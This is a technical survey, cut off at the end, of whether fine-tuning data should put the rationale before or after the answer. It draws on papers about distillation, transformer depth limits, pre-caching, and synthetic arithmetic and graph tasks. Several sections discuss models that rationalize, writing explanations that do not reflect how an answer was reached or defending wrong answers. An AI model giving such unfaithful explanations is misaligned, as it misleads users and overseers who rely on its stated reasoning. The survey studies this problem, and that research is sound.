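# Explanation before answer or answer before explanation in fine-tuning data

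## The two orders and what is at issue

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples suited to some purpose. Many of these sets give, for each question, an answer and a rationale, a short text that explains or derives the answer. The rationale comes before the answer in explanation-first data and after it in answer-first data. People write some rationales by hand, but in much recent work a larger model, the teacher, writes them to train a smaller model, the student, in a procedure called distillation. The motive is largely that large models are expensive to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed to run a single 175-billion-parameter model at 350 gigabytes or more.

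The order matters because it affects whether a model has to write out its reasoning before answering, which affects how much computation each answer takes and how often it is right. It also affects whether a reader can take the written explanation as an account of how the model reached the answer.

### One problem, three training targets

In a word problem from Hsieh and colleagues, Jesse's room measures 11 feet by 15 feet, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. The question is how much more she needs to cover the floor. The floor is 165 square feet, so the answer is 149 square feet. A training target is the text a model should learn to produce for a given input. The same question, rationale and answer can form three kinds of target.

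| Format | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-first | the question | The floor covers 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16 already, which leaves 165 − 16. Answer: 149 |
| Answer-first | the question | Answer: 149. The floor covers 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16 already, which leaves 165 − 16. |
| Separate-task, answer example | the word "label", then the question | 149 |
| Separate-task, rationale example | the word "rationale", then the question | The floor covers 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16 already, which leaves 165 − 16. |

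Hsieh and colleagues introduced the table's separate-task version. The prefix specifies which output the model should produce, and the answer and rationale never appear in the same sequence. Training minimizes *L*(label) + λ*L*(rationale), where λ sets the weight of the rationale loss.

The literature has no common vocabulary for these formats. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls explanation-first targets "pre-thinking", answer-first targets "post-thinking" and separate-task training "prefixes". *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) uses "Reason" and "Explain" for the two orders and has two variants of separate-task training, "Mix" and "Align". "Mix" randomly combines answer examples and rationale examples in the same batch and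 weights every token equally, so long rationales count for more than short answers. "Align" keeps both examples of a question together, averages the loss for each kind of output separately, then adds the two averages.

Chen and colleagues object that separate-task training cuts the link between the two outputs. In the carpet problem, the model's rationale need not lead to the number it gives under the other prefix.

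### Training and generation, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training splits each text into pairs, each made up of a context and the token that follows it. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a sentence about a cat on a mat: "The" is paired with "cat", "The cat" with "sat", and so on. For each pair, the network uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, in a single run called a forward pass. The penalty for that prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "149" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the correct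 token more probable.

A language model generates text by repeating a fixed computation for every token, as teaching material from LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore, describes it. The model scores the possible next tokens, the program picks one and appends it, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Written steps can help because the network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model that has just written "11 × 15 = 165" can use the 165 in the next pass and only has to subtract. A model that must write "149" straight after the question has to do both operations inside the network or get the number some other way.

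An answer-first model writes its answer before its rationale, so the rationale cannot change the answer. Anyone running the model can therefore stop it after the answer, losing only the explanation and using the same compute per question as a model trained on bare answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) note in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* that a student model trained this way does not need to write its reasoning at test time. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on rewards for training video generators, uses targets in which Yes or No precedes the explanation, and notes that an explanation in that position "cannot causally inform" the decision.

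That holds within a single reply, but during training the rationale can still affect answers, because its tokens add to the loss, which changes the weights that produce later answers. If training on rationales placed after the answer makes a model more accurate when it stops at the answer, the gain has to come from this change in the weights.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Where the rationale goes in the training target is a separate decision from where it goes when the model is used, and from whether its writer had seen the answer. People often conflate the three.

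A model can be run in a different order from the one it was trained on. Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways of running a model: "Direct" (the answer alone), "CoT" (chain of thought, or written reasoning and then the answer) and "Rationalize" (the answer and then a rationale). They run their separate-task models both directly and with written reasoning. A user can also impose an order. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test in which the experimenter asks for only a number and, where the software allows it, starts the model's reply with "Answer:" to leave no room for steps. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, switch the order with a prompt template and fine-tune one model on both orders. The software developer Armin Ronacher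 describes current reasoning models as trained to put their thinking into a scratchpad before the final answer.

This makes it harder to compare the two orders. If one student model trains and runs explanation-first and another trains and runs answer-first, they differ both in what they learned and in how much text they have to work with before answering. Making both answer immediately would remove the second difference, but an explanation-first student may be unable to do so. For that reason, Shi and colleagues did not test direct answering with their explanation-first models.

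The explanation-first order creates a further mismatch, because the answer always follows the data set's rationale in training but follows whatever rationale the student has just written in use. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* that the student's rationale may be inaccurate or misleading, and the answer then depends on it.

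Rationales also differ in whether their writer knew the correct answer. The writer of an answer-conditioned rationale saw the answer and had to reach or explain it, while the writer of an answer-blind rationale saw only the question. A few words in the teacher's prompt can make the difference. Chen and colleagues extended the common instruction to think step by step by asking why the answer is the given one. Hsieh and colleagues showed the teacher some worked examples, then had it produce the rationale and answer together from the question.

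A rationale can go before or after the answer, whether or not its writer knew the answer. For two of their three data sets, Liang and colleagues had a model write rationales with the correct answer in view, then placed the same text before the answer in one target and after it in another. An explanation-first target can therefore look like a derivation even though its writer knew the answer before writing the first step. The term "post-hoc" adds to the confusion because Liang and colleagues use it for both answer-first output and rationales written with knowledge of the answer.

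### The dispute

One view is that a model trained to give conclusions before their reasons must learn to work the conclusions out silently. The general argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, which is about training on ordinary text. Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, in response to people who thought a model trained on human writing had no reason to acquire abilities beyond those of the writers. One of his examples is a rap battle, which a person may take an hour to write but which the loss rewards a model for predicting on the fly. The same argument applies to the carpet problem. The data set's author could do the multiplication on paper, but a model trained on answer-first data incurs a high loss at "149" unless it assigns that number a high probability before any steps are written. No fixed guess does well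 across thousands of rooms of different sizes, so training favours weights that multiply and subtract.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that knowing what the loss would reward tells us little about what a particular network will learn, and this objection applies equally here. One commenter doubted that existing architectures could ever predict that well at any realistic size or with any realistic amount of data. So the disagreement is about whether the derivation fits into the computation available before the answer, and whether training finds it. Two operations on small numbers might fit where twenty would not. A student trained only on answers faces the same demand when predicting "149". On this view, the rationale therefore matters only if learning to write it after the answer somehow helps the network carry out the steps beforehand.

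The opposing view is that the student learns to guess and then justify the guess. It learns which answers tend to go with which wordings, and separately learns to write a plausible rationale for a given answer. The training data would encourage this because every rationale supports the answer before it. In a clean data set that answer is always right, so the student gets no practice in discovering that an answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues, who favour answer-first targets for many questions, describe how a student that has answered wrongly goes on to defend the error on odd grounds. They also accept that the explanation-first format is better suited to questions that have to be broken into sub-questions. Liang and colleagues frame the contrast between the orders as whether explanations "merely justify predictions or actively guide them".

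A third possibility is that the rationale only enriches the training signal, a phrase Wadhwa and colleagues use for one candidate explanation. A student learns very little about carpets from the bare answer 149. The rationale adds the fact that area is length times width. Hsieh and colleagues argue that a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn this. A student could learn such facts and answer better because of them without ever following the rationale's steps when it answers. On this account, the student's answers are better than guesses, but the explanation it writes may not describe how it reached them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers that sort prompts by safety, separates three things that could produce a gain from a rationale after the answer: the rationale's content, its agreement with the answer, and the length of the target.

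In Chen and colleagues' version, the rationale acts as an "error amplifier". A student that gets the answer wrong will write a rationale far from the teacher's, which will increase the loss on that example and concentrate training on hard cases. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary next-token training, where the context before the rationale holds the correct answer from the data set, whatever the student would have written. The student's wrong answer never enters the context, so the rationale has no error to amplify.

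### Latent derivation and rationalization as things one could observe

Latent derivation means that the network computes the steps leading to an answer internally before it writes any of them. If a student does this with the carpet problem, it should answer correctly when it has to reply at once, even for room sizes that were not in its training data. Correct answers alone are weak evidence of latent derivation, since memory or a shortcut can also produce them. A pattern in the network's internal activity that represents 165 before "149" appears would be better evidence. The evidence would be stronger still if an experimenter altered that pattern to represent 170 and the answer changed to 154.

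Rationalization means writing a justification for an answer that the model did not reach by the steps in the justification. A telling sign is that the answer depends on something the explanation leaves out, such as a hint in the prompt or the position of an option in a list. Another would be that interfering with the stated steps inside the network doesn't change the answer. One can also start the reply with a wrong answer, say 131, and see whether the model produces steps that arrive at 131. If it does, that would show that the model can justify a planted number, but it may still have derived 149 properly when left alone.

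An answer can be derived even when the explanation given for it is a rationalization. For example, a student might reach 149 silently by taking 150, adding 15 and subtracting 16, and then write out the textbook multiplication. Putting the rationale first doesn't guarantee an honest account either. *State over Tokens* describes how written reasoning can store state for the model's next steps without being an explanation that a reader could follow.

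Liang and colleagues propose asking a model each question in both orders and counting how often the two answers agree, which requires only the model's outputs. If explanations reflect the reasoning behind the answers, moving them should change few answers. The measure is easy to compute, but it can mislead in both directions. A model that always picks the first option will show perfect agreement. A model that can reach an answer such as 165 only by writing out the steps will change its answer when it has to answer first, because it relied on those steps.

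## What the training loss rewards under each order

### The same total, charged in different places

Write *q* for the question, *r* for the rationale and *y* for the answer. The probability of a rationale and an answer together, given the question, factors in two ways:

*p*(*r*, *y* | *q*) = *p*(*r* | *q*) × *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*) = *p*(*y* | *q*) × *p*(*r* | *q*, *y*)

Explanation-first training fits the probability of the explanation given the input, and the probability of the answer given the input and explanation. Answer-first training fits the probability of the answer given the input, and the probability of the explanation given the input and answer. Chen and colleagues write their training objectives this way, although their printed equations multiply the logarithms of the two probabilities, whereas the loss adds them. In either order, the product of the two probabilities is the joint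 probability of the explanation and answer given the input. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a model that had learned the true probabilities would have the same total loss in either order.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and two possible rationales, one arguing for each answer, and the rationale matches the answer in nine out of ten training examples. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the loss on a fifty-fifty guess is exactly 1. In the explanation-first order, nothing in the question favours either rationale, so the loss on the rationale is 1 bit. The model then gives the matching answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. In the answer-first order, the loss is 1 bit on the answer and 0.15 bits on the matching rationale. The total is about 1.15 bits in both orders, but the 1-bit loss falls on whichever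 part comes first. In the one example in ten where the rationale and answer don't match, the loss on the second part is 3.32 bits instead of 0.15, which brings the average over all examples to 1.47 bits in both orders.

This ideal model is also equally accurate in both orders. When it writes the rationale first, it has to pick one of the two without knowing which is right, so its answer is right half the time, no better than an immediate guess. Any difference in accuracy between real students must therefore come from limits on what a network can compute or on what training finds.

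In the carpet problem, the question fully determines the answer, so an ideal model would have zero loss on "149" whether it came before or after the explanation. A network that cannot do both operations in one pass is uncertain about the answer, but it can remove that uncertainty by writing out the steps first. The order therefore changes this network's total loss as well as which tokens the loss falls on.

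*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem that makes the difference easy to calculate. The input is a list of rotations drawn from a set of 60 (the group A₅), and the answer is the single rotation they combine into. A model that writes the running result after each rotation has to work out only one combination per token, so its loss can fall to almost zero. A model that must give the final rotation first, and can only guess, has a loss of log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, on that answer. Its loss on the running results that follow is no higher than if they had come first, so its total loss is 5.9 bits higher.

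### What one pass can compute

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input size, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Under standard conjectures, such a transformer cannot simulate every finite automaton (a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each) or decide whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another.

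If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the range of problems a transformer can solve expands slightly at most, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this helps. If the number of steps grows linearly with the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also finds that linearly many steps are enough to recognise everything a finite automaton can.

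Merrill and Sabharwal assume for these results that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length. For the positive results, they also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and cannot see the current one, and that the normalisation step is slightly generalised. They show that suitable weights exist for inputs of every length, but not that training will find them.

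A model that answers before explaining is as limited as a transformer that writes no reasoning steps, however long the explanation that follows. A proof by He and colleagues shows that training cannot remove this limit. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it, and show that no transformer can exceed this ceiling without writing out a chain of steps. They apply the same bound to models trained to internalize their reasoning, because these still answer in one pass.

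The bound matters most for long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), calculates how large a problem a given number of layers can handle. With 32 layers, a model can simulate an automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols or determine connectivity in graphs of up to 128 nodes. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion nodes. By these figures, a short word problem such as the carpet one is well within the depth limit, and latent derivation is possible in principle for much of what appears in fine-tuning data.

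Trained networks get less far. He and colleagues trained small transformers on the rotation problem without written steps. In one pass, the networks could correctly combine about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A lack of supervision does not explain these limits, because the networks were given the correct running result as a training target at every position of the input. Networks trained to write every running result solved all lengths up to 128, but their accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the level of chance, when the experimenters replaced the written steps with filler. So if a task is beyond a network's depth, no rationale placed after the answer can make the immediate answer reliable.

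### What training can find

A network may also fail to learn a computation that its depth allows. One of He and colleagues' tasks uses a different group of 60 elements, for which a circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem perfectly. Their networks without written steps reached only 25 per cent accuracy on lists of 128 elements because they did not learn that circuit.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable. In their main example, the input is a string of *d* bits, and half of the positions are relevant, but the learner does not know which. The answer is the parity of the relevant bits, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The intermediate steps give the parity of two relevant bits at a time, then combine these results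 in pairs until one remains.

Wies and colleagues show that when the steps come before the answer in the training sequence, a simple network learns the task with a number of examples and weight updates that grows only polynomially with *d*. Each step depends on just two earlier values, so each is easy to learn. After training, the network relies on its own steps, so mistakes can build up, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. They extend the result to every problem solvable in polynomial time. They also show, under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, that for some of these problems no polynomial-time learner that sees only questions and answers can beat chance by any fixed margin.

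The positive proof is for a recurrent network, an older design that carries one hidden state from token to token. The network has to be very wide, and training changes only the weights that update this state. Neither the positive result nor the hardness result covers answer-first training. The hardness result applies to learners trained without the steps, but an answer-first student is trained on them after the answer. The positive result requires the steps to be in the context when the network predicts the answer.

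The parity example suggests how steps after the answer could help. A shallow circuit with majority gates can count easily, so the difficulty is finding out which bits matter. A rationale shows this whether it comes before or after the answer. A student that learned the relevant positions from rationales could in principle use them when answering immediately, but only if learning to predict the rationale changes the computation that comes before the answer.

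### How loss on the rationale reaches the answer

The answer-first version of the carpet problem gives the question, then "Answer:", then "149", then the rationale, which begins "The floor covers 11 × 15 = 165". We treat each number as a single token. Training on this text connects the rationale to the earlier positions as follows.

1. The network processes the whole text at once. At every position, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the states in the layer below. Through attention, it can draw on the states at earlier positions as well as its own. The top state at "Answer:" supplies the probability for "149".
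2. At the equals sign after "11 × 15", the network has to predict "165". Attention there can read the lower-layer states at all earlier positions, including the numbers in the question and the word "Answer:".
3. Backpropagation, the method for finding how each part of the network affects the loss, works back from the loss on "165", through the attention, to the earlier states.
4. It continues to the weights that produced those states. Suppose "165" would have been more probable if the state at "Answer:" had held the product of 11 and 15. The update then shifts the weights towards producing a state that does.
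5. The network uses the same weights for every position and every question. On the next carpet problem, the product may therefore already be present at "Answer:", where higher layers can use it to predict the answer.

The rationale's loss does not directly reward that last use of the product. At later positions, each layer attends only to earlier positions' states from lower layers, so the top-layer state at "Answer:" feeds only the prediction of "149" and receives no gradient from the rationale's loss. The answer's own loss trains the network to turn a stored product into an answer. The rationale's loss also sends no gradient back through the token "149" to the model's prediction of it, because that token comes from the data set.

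Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give a formula for the whole update. Let ℓ*ⱼ* be the loss at position *j*, and imagine a separate copy *θᵢ* of the weights at each position *i*. The full gradient is then

∇ℓ = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*≥*ᵢ* ∇*θᵢ* ℓ*ⱼ*

Terms with *j* equal to *i* improve the prediction made at position *i*. Terms with *j* greater than *i* change the computation at position *i* to reduce the loss at a later position *j*. In both orders, some of these terms change the computation over the question to reduce the loss on the rationale. When the answer comes first, others change the computation at the position where the network predicts the answer, also to reduce the loss on the rationale. When the explanation comes first, others instead change the computation over the rationale to reduce the loss on the answer. Training on bare answers has no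 rationale terms.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the gradient further, into three parts defined relative to one hidden state. The "direct" part comes from the next prediction and passes through that state. The "pre-cached" part also passes through it but comes from later predictions. The "shared" part bypasses the state but still changes the weights that compute it. At "Answer:", the direct part favours whatever helps predict "149", and the pre-cached part favours whatever helps write the rationale. Rationales can also help through the shared part, since a network that learns to multiply while writing explanations can use the same weights when it reads the next question. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) masks the loss on the answer, which removes the direct part at this position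 and leaves the other two.

### Do networks prepare for later tokens?

A gradient path from later tokens shows only that training could make a network prepare for them. Wu and colleagues tested whether training does this. Under their pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes features at one position that don't help predict the next token but help with later ones. Under their breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token are the same ones that help with later tokens, so the network prepares for them without extra computation.

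"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" distinguishes pre-caching, where a network computes information at one position specifically for use at later ones, from breadcrumbs, where information computed for the current prediction also happens to help later. To separate the two, the paper trains some networks "myopically", blocking the gradient from each position's loss into hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic network can still read earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to make them more useful later. If its loss is higher than a normally trained network's, the gap measures how much pre-caching helps.

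The first experiment used a task in which a network benefits from preparing for later outputs. Each position receives a random number *x*. With probability *p*, the network has to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it repeats the current number. A two-layer network does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives and later adds up the stored values, because computing ten sines in a single layer is much harder. Normally trained networks learned to do this. At *p* = 0.3 their error was 0.003, against 1.03 for myopic networks and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Simple linear readouts, called probes, recovered each number's sine from the hidden state after the first layer. The normal networks kept a large advantage even at *p* = 0.01 (0.096 against 1.10), although the task then never uses about 90 per cent of the sines.

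On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 networks on passages of 64 tokens. The average loss per token was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network with no access to earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic network still got most of the benefit of context. In another test, they trained a network to predict only the next token while reading earlier states from a frozen, normally trained copy. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later positions raised the normal network's loss by only about 0.02. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do with ordinary text.

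They then fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between normal and myopic training widened with size. They also trained a GPT-2-sized network to multiply and found signs of pre-caching, with the network appearing to use padding digits as extra room for computation. Arithmetic resembles the content of many rationales more than web text does, so these results do not rule out latent derivation. The experiments did not measure it, however, because none of the training data put an answer before its explanation.

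Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap with very small models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. They also showed that pre-caching includes storing simple information about earlier tokens. In one of their toy tasks, a network has to record at each position whether the previous token was an A, so that a later layer can find the tokens that follow A. Myopic networks could not learn this. A gap between the two kinds of training therefore does not by itself show that a network computes future content.

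Rofin and colleagues' other results favour breadcrumbs as the explanation of how models predict several tokens ahead. In Google's Gemma 2, the features most useful for this tended to have a lower ratio of influence on later positions to influence on the next prediction. Features with a very high or very low ratio were more often related to code and other formal text. The researchers also studied how a network trained on moves in the board game Othello learned to represent squares with no bearing on the next legal move. The direct part of the gradient had no clear effect, the pre-cached part contributed somewhat, and the shared part contributed more. If fine-tuning on rationales works similarly, weights that the student learns while writing explanations could improve its answers more than any computation it does specifically to prepare for the explanation.

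### The easy route

Preparation reduces the training loss only if the network cannot easily predict the rationale without it, and an answer-first text usually makes the rationale easy to predict. When the network reaches "11 × 15 =", both factors are already in the context, so it can multiply them or add 16 to the 149 it has already read. At "165 − 16" it can copy both numbers, and the result is the answer at the start of the text. The network can do all this even if its state at "Answer:" did not hold 165. The rotation problem is similar because each running result follows from the previous one and one more rotation.

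As the network gets better at predicting the rationale in this way, the training pressure to prepare for it fades. The gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct token approaches one, so a well-predicted rationale contributes almost no gradient to earlier positions. Similarly, next-token training fails on some path-finding puzzles because the part of the path already shown makes the following tokens easy to predict without planning the route.

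In the two-answer example, reading the answer first reduces the loss on the rationale from 1 bit to an average of 0.47 bits. A student can achieve this reduction just by learning which rationale goes with which answer, which is the skill needed for rationalization. The loss on the answer itself is still a full bit, as it is in training on bare answers.

If a teacher skips steps in a rationale, the student may have more to compute at one position than it can manage there, as with the ten sines, and could gain by starting earlier. Starting earlier could also help when the opening words depend on the whole solution, for example when a rationale begins by naming the method. Rationales that are terse or announce a plan should therefore encourage more early computation than rationales that spell out every operation. But even a terse rationale follows a correct answer, and the student may be able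 to work backwards from that answer.

### What each account predicts

The loss permits all three accounts, so we need evidence from trained models to choose between them. The accounts can overlap, since a student might derive easy answers and guess hard ones. The table shows how each account predicts answer-first training will differ from training on bare answers, if that account describes the main effect. "Accuracy" means accuracy when the model stops at the answer. Corrupted rationales contain wrong steps, scrambled words or text from another question.

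A powerful enough probe could appear to find 165 in the network by multiplying 11 and 15 itself, since both numbers are in the question. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using linear probes and a target, sin(10*x*), that has almost no linear relation to *x*.

| Evidence | Latent derivation | Rationalization | Enriched training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises most on questions that need several steps, as long as the steps fit in one pass; carries over to new numbers | About the same as with bare answers | Rises where the rationale supplies a missing fact or points to the relevant part of the question, even if one step is enough |
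| Corrupted rationales | Wrong or scrambled steps remove the gain | Explanations get worse; answers barely change | Scrambled text that keeps the relevant words preserves much of the gain; text from another question does not |
| Loss masking | Masking the intermediate results removes the gain; training only on the rationale may keep part of it | Masking the rationale leaves answers unchanged; training only on the rationale does not improve them | Masking the informative words removes the gain; masking the connecting words matters little |
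| Probes | Intermediate values appear before the answer, and changing them changes the answer | No such values affect the answer; the explanation depends on the answer already written | Relevant facts or topics appear before the answer, but not a sequence of intermediate values that produces it |

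## Synthetic tasks in which every step is known

In a synthetic task, a program generates the training examples, so the experimenter knows every step between question and answer. The experimenter can also keep test questions out of the training data and calculate how often a guess or a shortcut would succeed. If a model that answers before writing any steps beats that rate on the test questions, it has done at least some of the computation without writing it out.

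### The order of digits in a sum

The order of digits matters even when an answer comes with no explanation. When a model writes the answer to 128 + 367 = 495 in the usual order, it has to start with the 4, which equals 1 + 3 only because the tens column carries nothing over. With 372 in place of 367, the hundreds digits are the same but the sum is 500. The model therefore has to work out the carries before it writes anything. If it writes the answer backwards, as 594, it can add 8 and 7, write 5 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and 1 and write 9, then add 1 and 3 and write 4. This way, each digit depends on only two digits of the question and one carry.

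Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a 10.6-million-parameter transformer from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. It got 87.18 per cent of sums right when the answer's digits were in the usual order and 99.97 per cent when they were reversed. In the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the network went abruptly from failure to near-perfect addition between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

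Even the lower figure is evidence of silent computation, because adding each column and ignoring the carries would give the right answer for only about 30 per cent of random three-digit sums. Memorization is not a good explanation either, because accuracy did not drop significantly when Lee and colleagues left as many as 500 numbers out of the training data.

The network may not use the method taught in schools. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers adding four numbers learned the digits in a different order from the one people use, whether the answers were written forwards or backwards. Lee and colleagues also found that reversing the answers in fine-tuning could lower the accuracy of models whose pretraining data included ordinary sums.

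### A path whose first step is the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a puzzle in which only one token is hard. In their path-star graph, several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. The points are labeled with random numbers, and the question lists all the connections in random order. Suppose the paths from 7 are 7 → 12 → 40 → 88 and 7 → 3 → 55 → 21, and the goal is 21. The correct output is 7, 3, 55, 21. The only choice is between 12 and 3, and a solver can make it by tracing back from the goal, since only 55 leads to 21 and only 3 leads to 55. The 3 is like an answer given first, and the points after it are like the steps that support it.

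In ordinary training, the network already has the 3 in its context when it predicts 55. It can find the connection that starts with 3 and copy the other end, then do the same for 21. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned to copy, nearly all the remaining loss comes from predicting the 3.

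That loss gives little information about how to reach the solution, because tracing back takes several lookups and a mistake in any of them leads to an unrelated point. A procedure that is nearly right therefore scores no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the procedure from the first token alone grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

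The experimenters trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model, which has no attention, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the experimenters supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed the path from that point to its end, except on graphs with many paths. The models had learned to continue consistently from any choice, right or wrong, as the rationalization account predicts for answer-first data.

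Reversing the target to 21, 55, 3, 7 removes the difficulty, because each point has only one predecessor to look up. Even models trained from scratch then solved the task. Neither a lack of data nor an inability to represent the solution therefore explains the failure in the forward order.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also kept the forward order but replaced the earlier points of the path with a placeholder during training, so that the network had nothing to copy from. In most settings it could not fit even the training data. But on some easier graphs it learned to solve new puzzles, and GPT-2 Large learned to predict the points nearest the goal accurately before the earlier ones. Targets that come after an answer can therefore help a network find it, provided the network cannot read the answer while predicting them, as it can in ordinary answer-first training.

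Later work has mostly changed the training loss. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several training objectives on eight-layer transformers. On graphs with five paths of length five, only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy, while models trained to predict several exact tokens ahead failed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) is more favourable to predicting exact tokens. It reports that a two-layer network trained to predict two tokens ahead learned to trace the path back from the goal, and that an eight-layer network showed the same attention patterns on graphs with five paths of five points.

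### Proofs and products in different orders

*Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training in Proof Generation* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024) tested the order of whole reasoning steps. In its "intuitively sequential order", everything that helps to find a step comes before that step. This can differ from textbook order. To show that *x*² + 4*x* + 5 is always positive, a textbook might rewrite it as *x*² + 4*x* + 4 + 1, then as (*x* + 2)² + 1, and only then mention that squares are never negative. The intuitively sequential order would start with the fact about squares, because it suggests the rewriting.

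Their logic task used 20,000 propositional logic theorems with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the proofs either in their original order, which fits the definition, or backwards. The model trained on the original order did better, by 11 per cent according to the paper's abstract and by 20 per cent according to its results section, which measures how often the model's proof commands prove the theorem. These proofs have no separate final answer, so the comparison shows only that the order of the steps matters.

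The multiplication task is closer to answer-first training. An and colleagues generated a million products of two four-digit numbers with worked steps, and arranged them in three ways: steps then answer, reversed steps then answer, and answer then reversed steps. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B on each version and also trained a Gemma model from scratch. All three models learned fastest with the steps in order. They eventually solved a few of the 1,000 test problems when trained with reversed steps before the answer, and none when trained with the answer first.

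An and colleagues report no evidence of models "looking forward" in training, meaning learning to use later steps to predict an earlier answer. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the answer-first version also reversed the steps and so differs from the best version in two ways. They also trained no model on bare answers, so we cannot tell whether the steps after the answer helped, hurt or made no difference. A score of zero could hide a small benefit.

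An and colleagues also argue that models learn false dependencies when the training text is in a bad order. The derivation begins by expanding a number, for example 2345 = 2×1000 + 3×100 + 4×10 + 5×1, which requires only the question. The pretrained models given the steps in order mastered this almost completely within 2,500 training steps. The answer-first models, which wrote the expansion last, took longer. The researchers suggest that these models first tried to predict it from the answer and the other steps. Another possible reason is that, in the test, these models wrote the expansion after their own wrong answer and faulty steps, which could have misled them.

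### Removing written steps gradually

A network may fail to answer directly because it cannot do the computation, as the depth limits discussed earlier would imply for long enough problems, or because it did not learn the computation in training. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) separated these possibilities for multiplication by first training a model to write its steps before the answer, then removing the steps a few tokens at a time while training continued.

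For 12 × 34, with all digits reversed, the question is 21 × 43, the steps are 84 + 063 (48 and 360 backwards), and the answer is 804. At the first stage, the target contains all the steps. The next target starts at "4 + 063", the one after at "+ 063", and so on until the answer directly follows the question. If *x* is the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the tokens of the steps and *y* is the answer, the loss after removing *s* tokens is

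−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

and *s* rises from 0 to *m*. The experiments on larger numbers removed eight tokens in each pass through the data. The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. The row on hidden states refers to an earlier method from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), in which an extra network learns to predict the internal activity of a teacher that writes its steps.

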